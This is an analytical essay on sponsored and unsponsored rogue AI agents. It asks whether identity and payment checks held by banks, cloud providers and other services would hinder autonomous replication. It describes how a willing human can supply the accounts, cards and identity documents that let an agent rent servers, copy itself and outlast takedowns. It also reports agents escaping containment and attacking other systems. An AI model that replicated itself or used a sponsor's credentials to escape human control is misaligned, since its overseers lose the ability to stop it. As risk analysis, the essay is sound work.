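# Human-Sponsored and Unsponsored Rogue AI Agents: Do Identity and Payment Checks Matter?

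## What are sponsored and unsponsored rogue AI agents?

A rogue AI agent is an AI agent that keeps acting outside the effective control of any responsible person or organisation. A sponsored rogue agent has help from a person or organisation that knowingly supplies accounts, money, hardware or legal identity. An unsponsored one has no knowing helper. People who forecast when AI agents could copy themselves and stay running often count identity checks and payment controls among the obstacles. Banks and many online services ask customers who they are, and an AI agent has no legal identity to give them unless a sponsor lends it one.

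A sponsored and an unsponsored rogue agent can run the same freely downloadable model on similar rented servers, and their software may be identical. The sponsored agent might belong to a man who started it, gave it the use of his cloud account and bank card, and now lets it do as it likes. The unsponsored agent has no owner, perhaps because the owner died or because it escaped from a test and nobody took charge of it. When a hosting company asks for a card and a phone number, the sponsored agent can give its owner's, while the unsponsored agent must get them some other way or go without.

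### Agents, weights and copies

A language model alone only produces text. An agent combines the model with a program called scaffolding, which turns the text into actions. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four early agents at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Their scaffolding sent the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model wrote out some reasoning and named its next action. The scaffolding then carried out that action on a virtual machine, such as running a command or opening a web page, added the result to the record, and sent the record back to the model for the next step. The loop ran until the agent finished or got stuck.

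A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them and has no list of who is running them.

Autonomous replication means that an agent obtains computing power and starts working copies of itself without human help. Kinniment and colleagues set a broader threshold, which they named autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent meets it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

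- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and try another

The METR researchers deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. In that case the agent would not need to escape, and a malicious person could retrain the model to bring out whatever abilities it had. Open-weight models are already in this situation, because anyone can download and retrain them.

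The list assumes that the agent does everything itself. A sponsor who pays for the servers removes the need to make money and most of the difficulty of getting computing power, leaving the agent to install itself and adapt. An agent well short of the 2023 threshold could therefore still spread with a willing person's help. This would not strictly be autonomous replication, because a human was involved, but the copies would run just as well.

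The METR tests gave an early hint of how much a human helper matters. The researchers gave their agents twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student, and the agents managed only the easiest. The agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers. Some tasks tested account creation, but for most tasks the researchers in effect acted as sponsors, supplying credentials so that they could measure other abilities. One task came with a cloud account, and another with an email account and a debit card. The models were GPT-4 and an early Claude, so the scores are a poor guide to agents in 2026, but evaluators still have to decide which accounts to give an agent before a test begins.

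### Copying the weights, or only the files

An agent might copy two quite different things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report of February 2026, uses the more demanding definition of self-replication, in which an agent deploys a complete working replica, with model weights, application code and the environment they run in, on other machines without human supervision.

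The easier version drew attention with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that gained many users from late January 2026. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a few plain text files, which hold each agent's character, instructions and memory. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the framework adds these files to the model's prompt when the agent wakes, and nothing needs to be compiled. The model can run on someone else's computers and answer requests over the internet.

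The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, published in March 2026, estimates that the files defining an agent total about 50 kilobytes. It conservatively estimates the weights of a leading model at one terabyte (500 billion parameters at two bytes each), which is twenty million times larger. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the files would upload in well under a second and the weights in about nine days.

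In the essay's example, Alice sets up an agent named BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to a hosting company where she has an account. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her credentials to rent a server, installs the public framework there, copies its files across and starts the new instance. This is harmless because Alice asked for the copy and can delete both agents in the morning. It would be worrying if she had stopped monitoring the agents, or if the copy ran somewhere she could not reach.

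An agent that copies only its files still depends on the company running the model, which can refuse to serve it. The essay's author therefore considers this threat nearer but milder than the copying of weights, and expects the two to merge as agents become able to run on open models. With open weights, a new copy can download the terabyte of weights from a public source instead of receiving it from its parent. Hardware large enough to run the model is still expensive, and somebody has to pay for it.

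Some cases fall in between. In the *persona self replication experiment*, posted in April 2026, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (adjusted its weights by further training) to support a particular character. They then had that character direct its own transfer onto an unmodified GPT-4o, and after that onto Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from a different family. They report that the original had a hard time telling the offspring from itself. This is a weak test, since the original was the judge and the experimenters had set it the task. Still, it shows that "a copy of the agent" can mean a copy of its behaviour on entirely different weights, which counting weight files would not detect.

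### What a person can have to do with it

"Sponsored" and "unsponsored" are the two ends of a range, and a single agent can move along it.

| The person's part | What the agent gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the agent and can stop it | The person's accounts, money and orders | Not rogue |
| Lends resources but does not direct it | The person's accounts, card or server | Sponsored, once it is outside the lender's effective control |
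| Launches it and leaves | Whatever the person left behind | Sponsored while the person knowingly keeps supplying it, unsponsored afterwards |
| Joins later | Whatever the recruit agrees to provide | Sponsored from then on |
| Is an unwitting victim | Whatever it took or obtained by deceit | Unsponsored |
| Nobody | What it can earn or find | Unsponsored |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "launch-and-detach" for starting an agent whose continued operation then no longer depends on what the person who started it intends. Some people want to do this. *Personality Self-Replicators* points to Automaton, whose creator likes the idea of releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Others will leave agents running when they die. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that outlive their principals, the people they acted for, on infrastructure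 where not even the deployer can take back the keys. If such an agent runs out of money, it goes bankrupt, but anyone can revive it with a small deposit. If a stranger did so knowingly, the unsponsored agent would become sponsored again.

A sponsor knowingly helps a rogue agent, whether out of ideology or because the agent persuaded or paid them. Someone who opens an account for a customer they know is an uncontrolled agent is a sponsor. A freelancer who does an hour's work for what looks like an ordinary client is not, though the agent may benefit just as much. Agents can also get resources from victims. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* observes that when OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, somebody else was paying for every machine they touched.

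Unsponsored agents also vary. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which asks whether the law could require every AI to have a responsible owner or guardian, distinguishes the "escaped" AI, whose owner still exists but has lost control, from the "orphan", whose guardian has disappeared. According to the paper, ownership and guardianship both fail where no identifiable human sponsor exists. Somebody can still be responsible for an escaped agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as a self-sustaining population of agents that runs without any principal's authorisation, and adds that its actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed it.

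### Where misuse ends

An agent that does what its owner tells it is not rogue, even if the instructions are harmful. If a man orders an agent to send fraudulent emails and it does, he has committed fraud, using the agent as a tool. The man from the opening is a difficult case because he lends his accounts but gives no orders.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for a principal, from its ownership. The owner is whoever keeps the agent running and can stop it. The principal and the owner can be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent on a customer's instructions. An agent can also have an owner but no principal, in which case the owner is responsible for it. The lender is an owner of this kind.

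To judge whether the man controls the agent, it makes more sense to ask what would happen if he tried to stop it, and whether anyone who might try is watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, control is not lost while the man can cancel his card and watch the agent halt. This overstates his control in at least two situations. If the agent has set up copies of itself on servers he does not know about, cancelling the card may shut down only some of them. And a lender who has resolved never to interfere provides no more control than one who cannot.

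A sponsored rogue agent can fairly be described as indirect misuse by its lender while it depends on him for everything, because finding and arresting him would end the problem. That description no longer fits once the agent can carry on without him, and it never explains the agent's behaviour, because the lender did not choose it. The distinction makes little difference to a bank's identity check, since the customer on file is the same real person whether he directs the agent or merely lets it act as it likes.

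Research on loss of control tends to leave out this middle ground. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only cases that no human intended, so it excludes agents released on purpose. It also places loss of control at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. That fits a company's own deployment better than open weights, which the developer can't steer once they are published. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) covers both intentions, treating humans who deliberately deploy self-replicating agents and agents that replicate on their own initiative as separate threats. Every model that completed its experiments is publicly available, so both threats draw on the same models. But this division is based on who starts the replication, while sponsorship depends on who keeps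 the agent supplied. An agent may start replicating on its own initiative and still have an owner who is willing to keep paying for it.

### Self-sovereign agents

At the far end from the obedient tool is the agent that pays its own way. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires and spends enough to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor.
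- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

They describe four levels leading to this state. At Level 1 the agent is "sponsor-bound", meaning that a person supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. Ending it is trivial and can be done by stopping the process or revoking the credentials.

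Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own funds and breaks even, meaning E[R] ≥ C. Here R is its revenue over some period, such as a week, and C is everything it spends in that period: running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The agent still runs on one host or behind one account tied to an identity, so closing that host or account stops it no matter how much money it has.

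At Level 3 the agent treats any single server as disposable and sets up new instances as old ones disappear. According to Qu and colleagues, new copies must start faster than providers or authorities take them down by closing the agent's accounts, servers or funds. At Level 4 the agent also rewrites its own strategies and code when platforms respond, and launch-and-detach becomes fully possible. To keep the analysis tractable, Qu and colleagues assume that even at this level the developer sets the top-level goal, such as survival or steady revenue, and the agent does not revise it.

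An agent that wins the Level 3 race on average can still die out if it has few copies. In the standard birth-and-death model, each copy independently starts new ones at rate s and is lost at rate d. When s is larger than d, a lineage that begins with n copies eventually dies out with probability (d/s)ⁿ. If copies start 10 per cent faster than they are lost, a lineage that begins with one copy has a 91 per cent chance of extinction, compared with about 39 per cent for ten copies and under 1 per cent for fifty. Real takedowns are worse for the agent than the model assumes, because a provider that finds one copy may find the rest the same way. But a sponsor who keeps the files on a disk at home can restart the lineage after it dies out, as often as they like.

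None of the ladder's levels describes that arrangement. The levels are cumulative, so an agent is supposed to fund itself before it learns to persist by copying itself. An agent whose sponsor pays for a dozen servers could have the persistence of Level 3 with the finances of Level 1. Qu and colleagues ask how an agent might outgrow its sponsor, but a sponsored agent never needs to.

Sovereignty also differs from going rogue. In his 2026 essay *On the Loose*, published on his site Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were rogue because no human knew of or approved what they did, but not sovereign because their weights never left OpenAI's computers and somebody could still have shut them down. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly separates breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of confinement,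 which agents have already done, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. The same contrast appears in Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington published after four AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations in summer 2026. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described the worry as being about agents that never stop, as opposed to agents that go rogue on a task.

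Ball also thinks some self-sovereign agents may be law-abiding and useful, and he would keep the word "rogue" for those that are not. The definition at the start of this section depends instead on whether anyone controls the agent. An agent that earns money honestly with nobody in charge of it is therefore rogue under that definition, but Ball would call it only self-sovereign.

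## What do identity and payment checks verify, and what can a willing person supply?

An agent that earns its own money still has to spend it, and almost every business that might accept it keeps accounts in the names of people and companies. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) traces this difficulty to legal status. States give people birth certificates and identity numbers, which let them open bank accounts, sign contracts and answer for their debts, but software gets neither. A company founded for the agent would still need human directors or beneficiaries. Xu proposes a separate blockchain economy for agents to end this dependence.

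How far the dependence holds a rogue agent back depends on what the checks establish. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which the law requires of banks and some other firms, verify a customer's legal identity and so establish that a real person or company holds the account. Payment controls are the card, bank and fraud-screening rules that estimate whether a payment is legitimate and decide whether it goes through. A bank can carry out both perfectly without knowing that an AI agent is operating the account.

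### Banks and cards

The bank account matters most because so much else depends on it. A debit card draws money from the account, a freelance platform pays into it, and a cloud provider charges the card.

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for an individual. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give a passport number instead. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify the details. It can look at a passport or driving licence, or compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database, which is useful when the customer never visits a branch. For a company, it can rely on documents such as certified articles of incorporation.

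The bank needs procedures that let it form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", but it doesn't have to be certain. If it can't form that belief, the procedures must cover when to refuse or close the account and when to file a report with the authorities. The bank must also check the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

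None of this concerns who uses the account from day to day. Guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the anti-money-laundering rules, says the duty applies to a "customer", who is generally a person. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, covers accounts opened by an agent, in the old legal sense of someone who acts for another person. The customer is then the person the agent acts for, and the bank must identify that person.

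Under this rule, if a man opens an account on behalf of a stranger, the bank has to identify the stranger. If he opens one for an AI agent to use, there is no second person to identify, so on a natural reading of the rule he is the customer and his own details are the right ones. Criminals who use a stranger's account need the stranger to conceal them, but an AI agent's sponsor has nobody to conceal, at least as far as this rule is concerned.

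Monitoring after the account opens is more of an obstacle. According to FinCEN's guidance, identifying customers is only one part of a bank's duties, which also include reporting suspicious activity. Banks therefore watch transactions for patterns that don't fit the customer. Gorelov points out in a December 2025 opinion piece, *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, that banks built their monitoring systems to find abnormal human behaviour. He gives the example of a woman who tells her AI assistant to check her balance daily and move anything over $2,000 into savings. These constant automatic transfers can confuse the systems even though she has done nothing wrong.

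So a rogue agent using a sponsor's account might set off alarms too. Usually, the bank then blocks the card payment and asks the cardholder whether he made it. If a thief has the card, the cardholder says no and the bank cancels it. If the cardholder is sponsoring the agent, he confirms the payment, which he did authorise. Fraud screening depends on the account holder's answer, and a sponsor wants the payment to go through. But the bank can report laundering patterns without asking him.

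American regulators may soon tighten the identity rules. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Directing Federal Financial Regulators to Address Risks* (2026) describes an order of 19 May that directs the Treasury and other regulators to propose stronger customer identification and due diligence. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the order also tells regulators to account for the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates. The order focuses on immigration status and criminal finance. Stricter document checks at banks would exclude some people who lack the documents, but would barely affect a sponsor with a passport and a tax number.

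### Cloud providers

A replicating agent needs computers, and renting them usually takes much less paperwork than opening a bank account. Large cloud companies typically ask for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, as a company policy meant to ensure they get paid and to keep out fraudsters. Many also give new customers little or no access to their most powerful chips until the customer requests more. After signup, the companies watch for unpaid bills, sudden jumps in use and complaints of attacks from the customer's machines.

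The US government has tried to make this a legal duty. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, requires the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American providers would verify the identity of foreign customers (Commerce Department, 2024). The Department's export-control bureau, BIS, invited early comments in September 2021 and drew on them for a full proposal in January 2024. The rules were aimed at Chinese and Russian hackers who rented American servers so that their attacks would come from a domestic address. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that cloud companies vehemently opposed the idea, objecting to the cost and arguing that sophisticated actors would easily fool them with fake identification.

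AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the rule's text and lists it as proposed but not enacted. Commerce appears neither to have finalised the rule nor formally withdrawn it, so it binds nobody. It is still the closest thing to a detailed American plan for identity checks on computing power.

Under the proposal, a provider would have to obtain a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, and verify the customer's identity before opening the account. The provider would also have to log the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access, and keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Free trials would count as accounts. If the provider could not work out who a customer was, it could refuse the account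 or restrict and monitor it.

One stated purpose of the access logs is to verify, on an ongoing basis, that the foreign customer still owns or controls the account. This comes closer than any other American rule discussed here to checking who is operating the account. If all the activity on a private customer's account came from rented servers in another country at every hour of the day, a provider might reasonably wonder whether the customer was still operating it. The provider might also conclude that the customer had written a script, which is an ordinary use of a cloud account.

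Once the provider had verified that a customer and any beneficial owners were US persons, which includes anyone located in the United States, the rest of the rule would not apply. An AI agent would not count as a beneficial owner, because the definition covers only natural persons who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 per cent of it. If an agent made every decision at a small company, the provider would record the company's human owners.

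The cloud industry's complaint about fake documents therefore misses the sponsored agent. A foreign sponsor could comply in full with genuine ones.

A more recent rule deals with a different problem. It controls remote access to advanced AI chips and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Under what Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls a "know your customer" component, suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves such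 customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

The threshold of twelve million units of computing power equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. A model with a terabyte of weights needs about sixteen of these chips, so a single customer could run some 47 copies before reaching the limit. The limit applies only to customers headquartered in certain places, so a private sponsor in Ohio or Lyon is outside the rule at any size.

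### Phones, freelance work and model providers

Many services send a code by text message before they will open an account. Some countries require phone companies to record an identity document for every SIM card, and others let the companies decide. A sponsor who already owns a phone can pass the code on to the agent, which removes part of the trouble that Kinniment and colleagues' agents had creating accounts.

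Freelance platforms have strict checks because their clients want to know whom they are hiring. A platform may ask for an identity document and a live photograph or video call, and will pay earnings only to an account in the worker's name. Most of these checks are company policy, but European Union tax law also requires platforms to collect the name, address and tax number of people who sell personal services through them and to report what they earn. Afterwards, the platform watches for client complaints, shared accounts and logins from unexpected places. A live photograph protects well against the use of a stolen passport, but not against a willing person who presents their own.

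Some model providers now ask for identity documents too. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. A person had to present a government-issued document, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This company policy matters for agents that copy only their files and rent the model. The 90-day limit is sensible because it restricts how many verified organisations one helpful person can supply. Providers can also read what passes through their systems and cut off customers who break the rules.

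With open weights no provider asks for anything or monitors use afterwards, so a sponsor adds nothing at this step.

### Exchanges, stablecoins and the European rules

Ordinary money generally has to pass through a bank or similar institution, which can freeze it. Cryptocurrency doesn't, and an agent can create a wallet without providing identification. Marino and Juels (2026) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that governments have therefore put identity checks where cryptocurrency meets the rest of the economy, including at exchanges that swap it for ordinary money and at custodial wallets, where a company holds the customer's keys. These firms must typically identify customers and halt suspicious transactions. A sponsor with a verified exchange account can turn an agent's cryptocurrency into dollars and pay its hosting bill, though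 a run of unexplained deposits may lead the exchange to ask where the money came from.

The GENIUS Act of 2025 treats authorised issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar, as financial institutions that must identify and verify their account holders. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the banking regulators, would put this requirement into effect. Comments closed on 21 August. Until a final rule applies, issuers have the lighter duties of money transmitters. They need not run a full customer identification programme, but they must collect identifying details for transfers above $3,000 and in some cases verify them.

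The Act refers to "account holders with the permitted payment stablecoin issuer", which on its face describes people who deal with the issuer directly. It is much less clear that the phrase covers someone who receives the coins from a third party, which is most likely how an agent would get them, as payment for work.

From 10 July 2027, an EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, will apply to both banks and cryptocurrency firms. They will have to obtain a customer's names, date and place of birth, nationality and usual place of residence, and verify the customer's identity. They will not be allowed to keep anonymous bank or cryptocurrency accounts. As under current law, they will have to understand the purpose of the customer relationship and monitor it throughout.

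The regulation also keeps an older duty to identify any person who acts on a customer's behalf and to check that this person has authority to do so. An AI agent moving money for a customer is not a person and has no identity to verify. Although a loose reading would make this a good rule for agents, the bank would end up with only the customer's name, which it already had.

### What an honest sponsor says, and what he signs

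Suppose Daniel runs an open-weight model as an agent and lets it do as it likes. He opens a bank account with his real name, address, tax number and passport, and the bank correctly concludes that it knows who he is. If someone asks what the account is for, he can say that he will use it to pay for servers and receive freelance income. This leaves out the agent, but nobody asked about it. He would have to lie only if the bank asked whether he personally controlled every payment, and the identity rules do not require that question.

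For most services, Daniel passes the checks because he is the kind of customer they are meant to admit. He isn't helping the agent "get round" them, as people sometimes say of sponsors.

Card agreements, however, commonly require cardholders to keep their details secret and not let others use the card. Whether software counts as "others" is debatable, particularly now that card companies themselves invite agents to pay. Gorelov notes that under American rules on electronic transfers and consumer credit, banks may not be liable for losses caused by an AI agent that the customer authorised. If so, Daniel must pay for whatever his agent buys.

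Daniel is most likely to be breaking the terms of the freelance platform. Profiles are personal, and platforms usually forbid holders from letting anyone else work under them. If the agent writes to clients under Daniel's name and photograph, the clients can also fairly complain that they were deceived. He could avoid that by telling them an AI does the work, if the platform allows it, though he would lose some customers.

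Cloud contracts are generally less strict with a human sponsor. They make the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, and running automated software is ordinary use. Leaving an agent unsupervised would probably not break the terms until it sent spam or attacked someone. A model provider's terms may forbid sharing access or require human oversight for certain uses. Open-weight licences can also contain restrictions, but a developer who cannot see who is running the model will have trouble enforcing them.

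A company can close an account for breaking these terms, but it has to notice the violation first, and it has one less reason to check once it has verified Daniel's passport.

### Payments under a mandate

Payment companies have started to build systems in which an AI agent pays openly as an agent. Marino and Juels list several that let agents use existing card networks or bank accounts to buy things for consumers. These systems share the idea of a mandate, a record of what the person has allowed the agent to do.

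Google published its version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 with a group of payment companies. The user signs mandates cryptographically, so others can check that they are genuine and unaltered. If the user is present, he approves a cart mandate, which fixes the goods and the price. If he'll be away, he signs an intent mandate beforehand that sets what the agent may buy and any limits, such as a maximum price or an expiry date. A third, the payment mandate, goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card, and shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

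In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced the programmes Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for a particular agent or use. A customer proves to his bank that he is the cardholder, agrees to the agent's access and can set spending limits. The token can be traced to his card account, and the bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card.

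These systems record much more than an ordinary card payment does. The bank still knows Daniel from its original KYC check, and it now also learns that software made the purchase and what he allowed it to do. This is valuable evidence in a dispute, but it is less useful for dealing with rogue agents. A signature shows only that Daniel agreed on the day he signed. He may since have stopped paying attention, and he might not stop the agent if it misbehaved. He can sign generous limits if his bank accepts them, and he can still ignore the system and hand over an ordinary card number.

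They would do more if merchants and banks refused agents that paid any other way. To do that, a merchant would have to tell an agent using a card number from a human using one. Proposals to give agents their own identifiers are meant to address the same problem.

### The same agent with and without a sponsor

Suppose Daniel's agent repairs websites for small businesses. The agent runs on a model small enough for one rented chip, and it plans to start a second copy of itself. Another agent has the same weights and plan, but it has no human sponsor and is not using a victim's accounts.

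| Service | Who requires the check | Daniel's agent | The same agent with no sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account and card | Law | Uses accounts that Daniel opened with true details | Has no true details to give |
| Cloud server | Company policy | Uses Daniel's card and phone, and he can ask for more capacity | Stops at the card or phone step, unless a provider needs neither |
| Phone number | Law in some countries, company policy in others | Gets codes from Daniel's phone | Needs a number from somewhere else |
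| Freelance platform | Mostly company policy, plus tax law in the EU | Works under Daniel's profile, probably against the terms | Stops at the document, the photograph or the payout |
| Rented closed model | Company policy | Uses Daniel's account, verified if necessary | Stops wherever the provider wants a card or document |
| Open-weight model | Nobody | Downloads it | Downloads it |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Law | Converts its earnings through Daniel's account | Cannot convert them there, but can hold them in its own wallet |

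The checks in these rows are related. Daniel can satisfy nearly all of them in an afternoon with a bank account, a phone and a passport. The agent without a sponsor has to get past each one separately, and failing at the bank also makes it harder to get a cloud server and freelance work.

Daniel's help has limits unrelated to his identity. If the chip costs $2 an hour, a reasonable assumption, each copy costs about $1,440 a month. He might put the second copy on his card without drawing attention. Ten copies would cost $14,400 a month, which exceeds many personal credit limits and would look unusual for someone who used to spend $600. He could explain the spending, but he would still have to pay for it, or the agent would have to earn the money.

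## Does a willing sponsor make these checks irrelevant to replication forecasts?

Forecasts of when AI agents could spread by themselves mostly concern agents with no human sponsor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey chapter in an AI safety textbook, reviewed tests of autonomous replication up to September 2025. Models could already start cloud servers, write code that spreads itself, and copy out their own weights where security was simple. They broke down on long chains of steps, struggled to fix errors, and could not reliably set up working copies. Grey and Segerie conclude that the gap "appears concentrated in a few areas": passing identity checks, keeping copies running, and getting past realistic security. They think these barriers could fall within a few model generations.

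Identity checks differ from the other items on that list because a better model still won't have identity documents, though it will probably be better at repairing a broken server. Xu goes further than Grey and Segerie and calls such barriers "insurmountable" for agents. Qu and colleagues say only that agents face significant challenges with ordinary banking, so their self-sovereign agent spends cryptocurrency directly on servers. All of them describe an agent without human help. With Daniel's help, the agent can pass the checks without any improvement in the model.

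### The argument for irrelevance

The objection to counting identity checks as an obstacle has four premises:

1. The weights of a model that can run such an agent are public.
2. At least one person who holds them is willing to sponsor an agent.
3. A willing person passes the identity and payment checks.
4. One success is enough, because the agent can copy itself from there.

If all four hold, a lasting population of rogue agents appears even if the checks stop all unsponsored agents. A forecaster is then wrong to add two years to her estimate because an AI agent can't open a bank account, since the first agent to spread will be one that never had to open one.

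Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, describes a scenario along these lines that branches off from the better-known scenario of the same name. A company develops the first model able to replicate without human control in early 2026, and a sufficiently capable model becomes openly available about six months later. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others release it on purpose, usually with some cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running, 70 per cent of them to make money. Governments impose strict customer checks on cloud companies only in early 2027, when there are about a million copies. Many agents get past the new checks by hacking or with help from people they pay, persuade, deceive or coerce.

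November 2026 is a month away, and nobody has publicly documented anything close to 100,000 rogue agents. The scenario is more useful for its order of events than for its dates. In it, sponsors come first, and strict checks arrive too late to affect the first wave. That order is partly an assumption, since cloud companies already ask for a card and a phone number, but the sponsors in Ånestrand's scenario could supply those too.

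### Replication for an owner's profit

An earlier exchange raises the possibility that the first agents to replicate will not be rogue. Segerie (2024) argues in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that if a suitable chip rents for $1 an hour, an agent that steadily earns more than that can pay for copies, which pay for more copies.

A reader replied on the forum that "non-autonomous" replication would come first. If an agent can earn more than it costs to run, its human owner can keep the profit, so somebody will start a company that sells AI services and rents more and more computing power. The company will let its agents learn from the results to raise profits, and will also have them set up servers because that work is tedious. By then the agents will be earning money, renting computers and starting copies of themselves, but the company will still be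 able to shut down any that malfunction.

Identity checks don't hinder any of this, because the company has directors, a tax number and a bank account. The reader thought it might already be happening in 2024 and was certain that each part existed separately.

The second half of the reply is that companies like this would compete with independent agents for the same customers and chips. The price of AI services would fall, or the price of computing would rise, until the two were equal, leaving no profit for an agent that depends on it.

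This partly supports the argument for irrelevance, because replication is easier with a person's paperwork and so should happen earlier that way. But it also weakens the second premise. An owner who wants profit has a good reason to keep control of the agent, since otherwise it can stop paying him. People who would let the agent go need some other motive, and there are presumably fewer of them.

The price argument also applies much more strongly to unsponsored agents than to sponsored ones. Suppose competition has pushed earnings down to the $1 an hour that a chip costs, and a rogue agent loses 10 cents an hour to closed accounts and failed payments. Without a sponsor, every copy runs at a loss and the population dies out. A sponsor could keep ten copies running by covering their losses, which come to $720 a month.

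Competition would not squeeze out all profit, though. Law-abiding companies don't compete for illegal work, and many of the agents in Ånestrand's scenario turn to illegal methods. Prices also take time to settle, so an agent that starts early could build up savings first.

The reader found company-run agents slightly less alarming than independent ones, because managers have legal authority over them. An agent would have to win the managers over by payment, persuasion or blackmail before it could become very powerful. But the reader saw no obvious point where anyone would step in, because each stage looks like ordinary business.

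### Two routes to a lasting population

The argument for irrelevance is really a claim about probabilities, so it helps to write them down. Let p_s be the chance that a lasting population of rogue agents with sponsors arises in a given year, and p_u the chance that a lasting population without sponsors does. If the two are independent, the chance that neither arises is (1 − p_s)(1 − p_u). The chance of at least one is therefore:

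P = 1 − (1 − p_s)(1 − p_u)

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. The last column assumes that the yearly chances stay the same for four years.

| Case | p_s | p_u | P in one year | P over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Better checks halve the unsponsored chance | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.80 |
| Something also reduces the sponsored chance | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

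Halving p_u lowers the yearly chance by only 3.5 percentage points, which is small but not negligible. In general, any cut in p_u reduces P by that cut multiplied by (1 − p_s). P therefore falls by 70 per cent of the cut when p_s = 0.30, but by only 5 per cent of it when p_s = 0.95, at which point the checks could fairly be called irrelevant to the forecast.

The argument therefore works only if its premises are nearly certain. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of holding this year and treats them as independent, p_s is about 0.41. The final forecast then still falls by 59 per cent of any cut in p_u.

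The two routes are not independent. Better open models, cheaper chips or slower takedowns would help agents with and without sponsors. Sponsored agents can also become unsponsored, if their sponsors die or lose interest and the agents keep running. But a serious outbreak of sponsored agents might frighten governments into introducing checks that hinder unsponsored ones.

Whatever the dependence, P is at least the larger of the two chances and at most their sum, so with 0.30 and 0.10 it lies between 0.30 and 0.40. At 0.30, unsponsored populations arise only in years when sponsored ones do, so halving p_u doesn't change P. Shared causes move P toward 0.30, which supports the argument that the checks are irrelevant, and they seem likely to outweigh the influences in the other direction.

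### What forecasting questions count

How much p_u matters also depends on the event being forecast. Checks hardly affect the chance that some agent copies itself to a server its owner has paid for, but they greatly affect the chance that a population of agents keeps going with no human help. Public forecasting questions about self-replicating AI fall between these two events, and their rules on human help differ more than their titles suggest.

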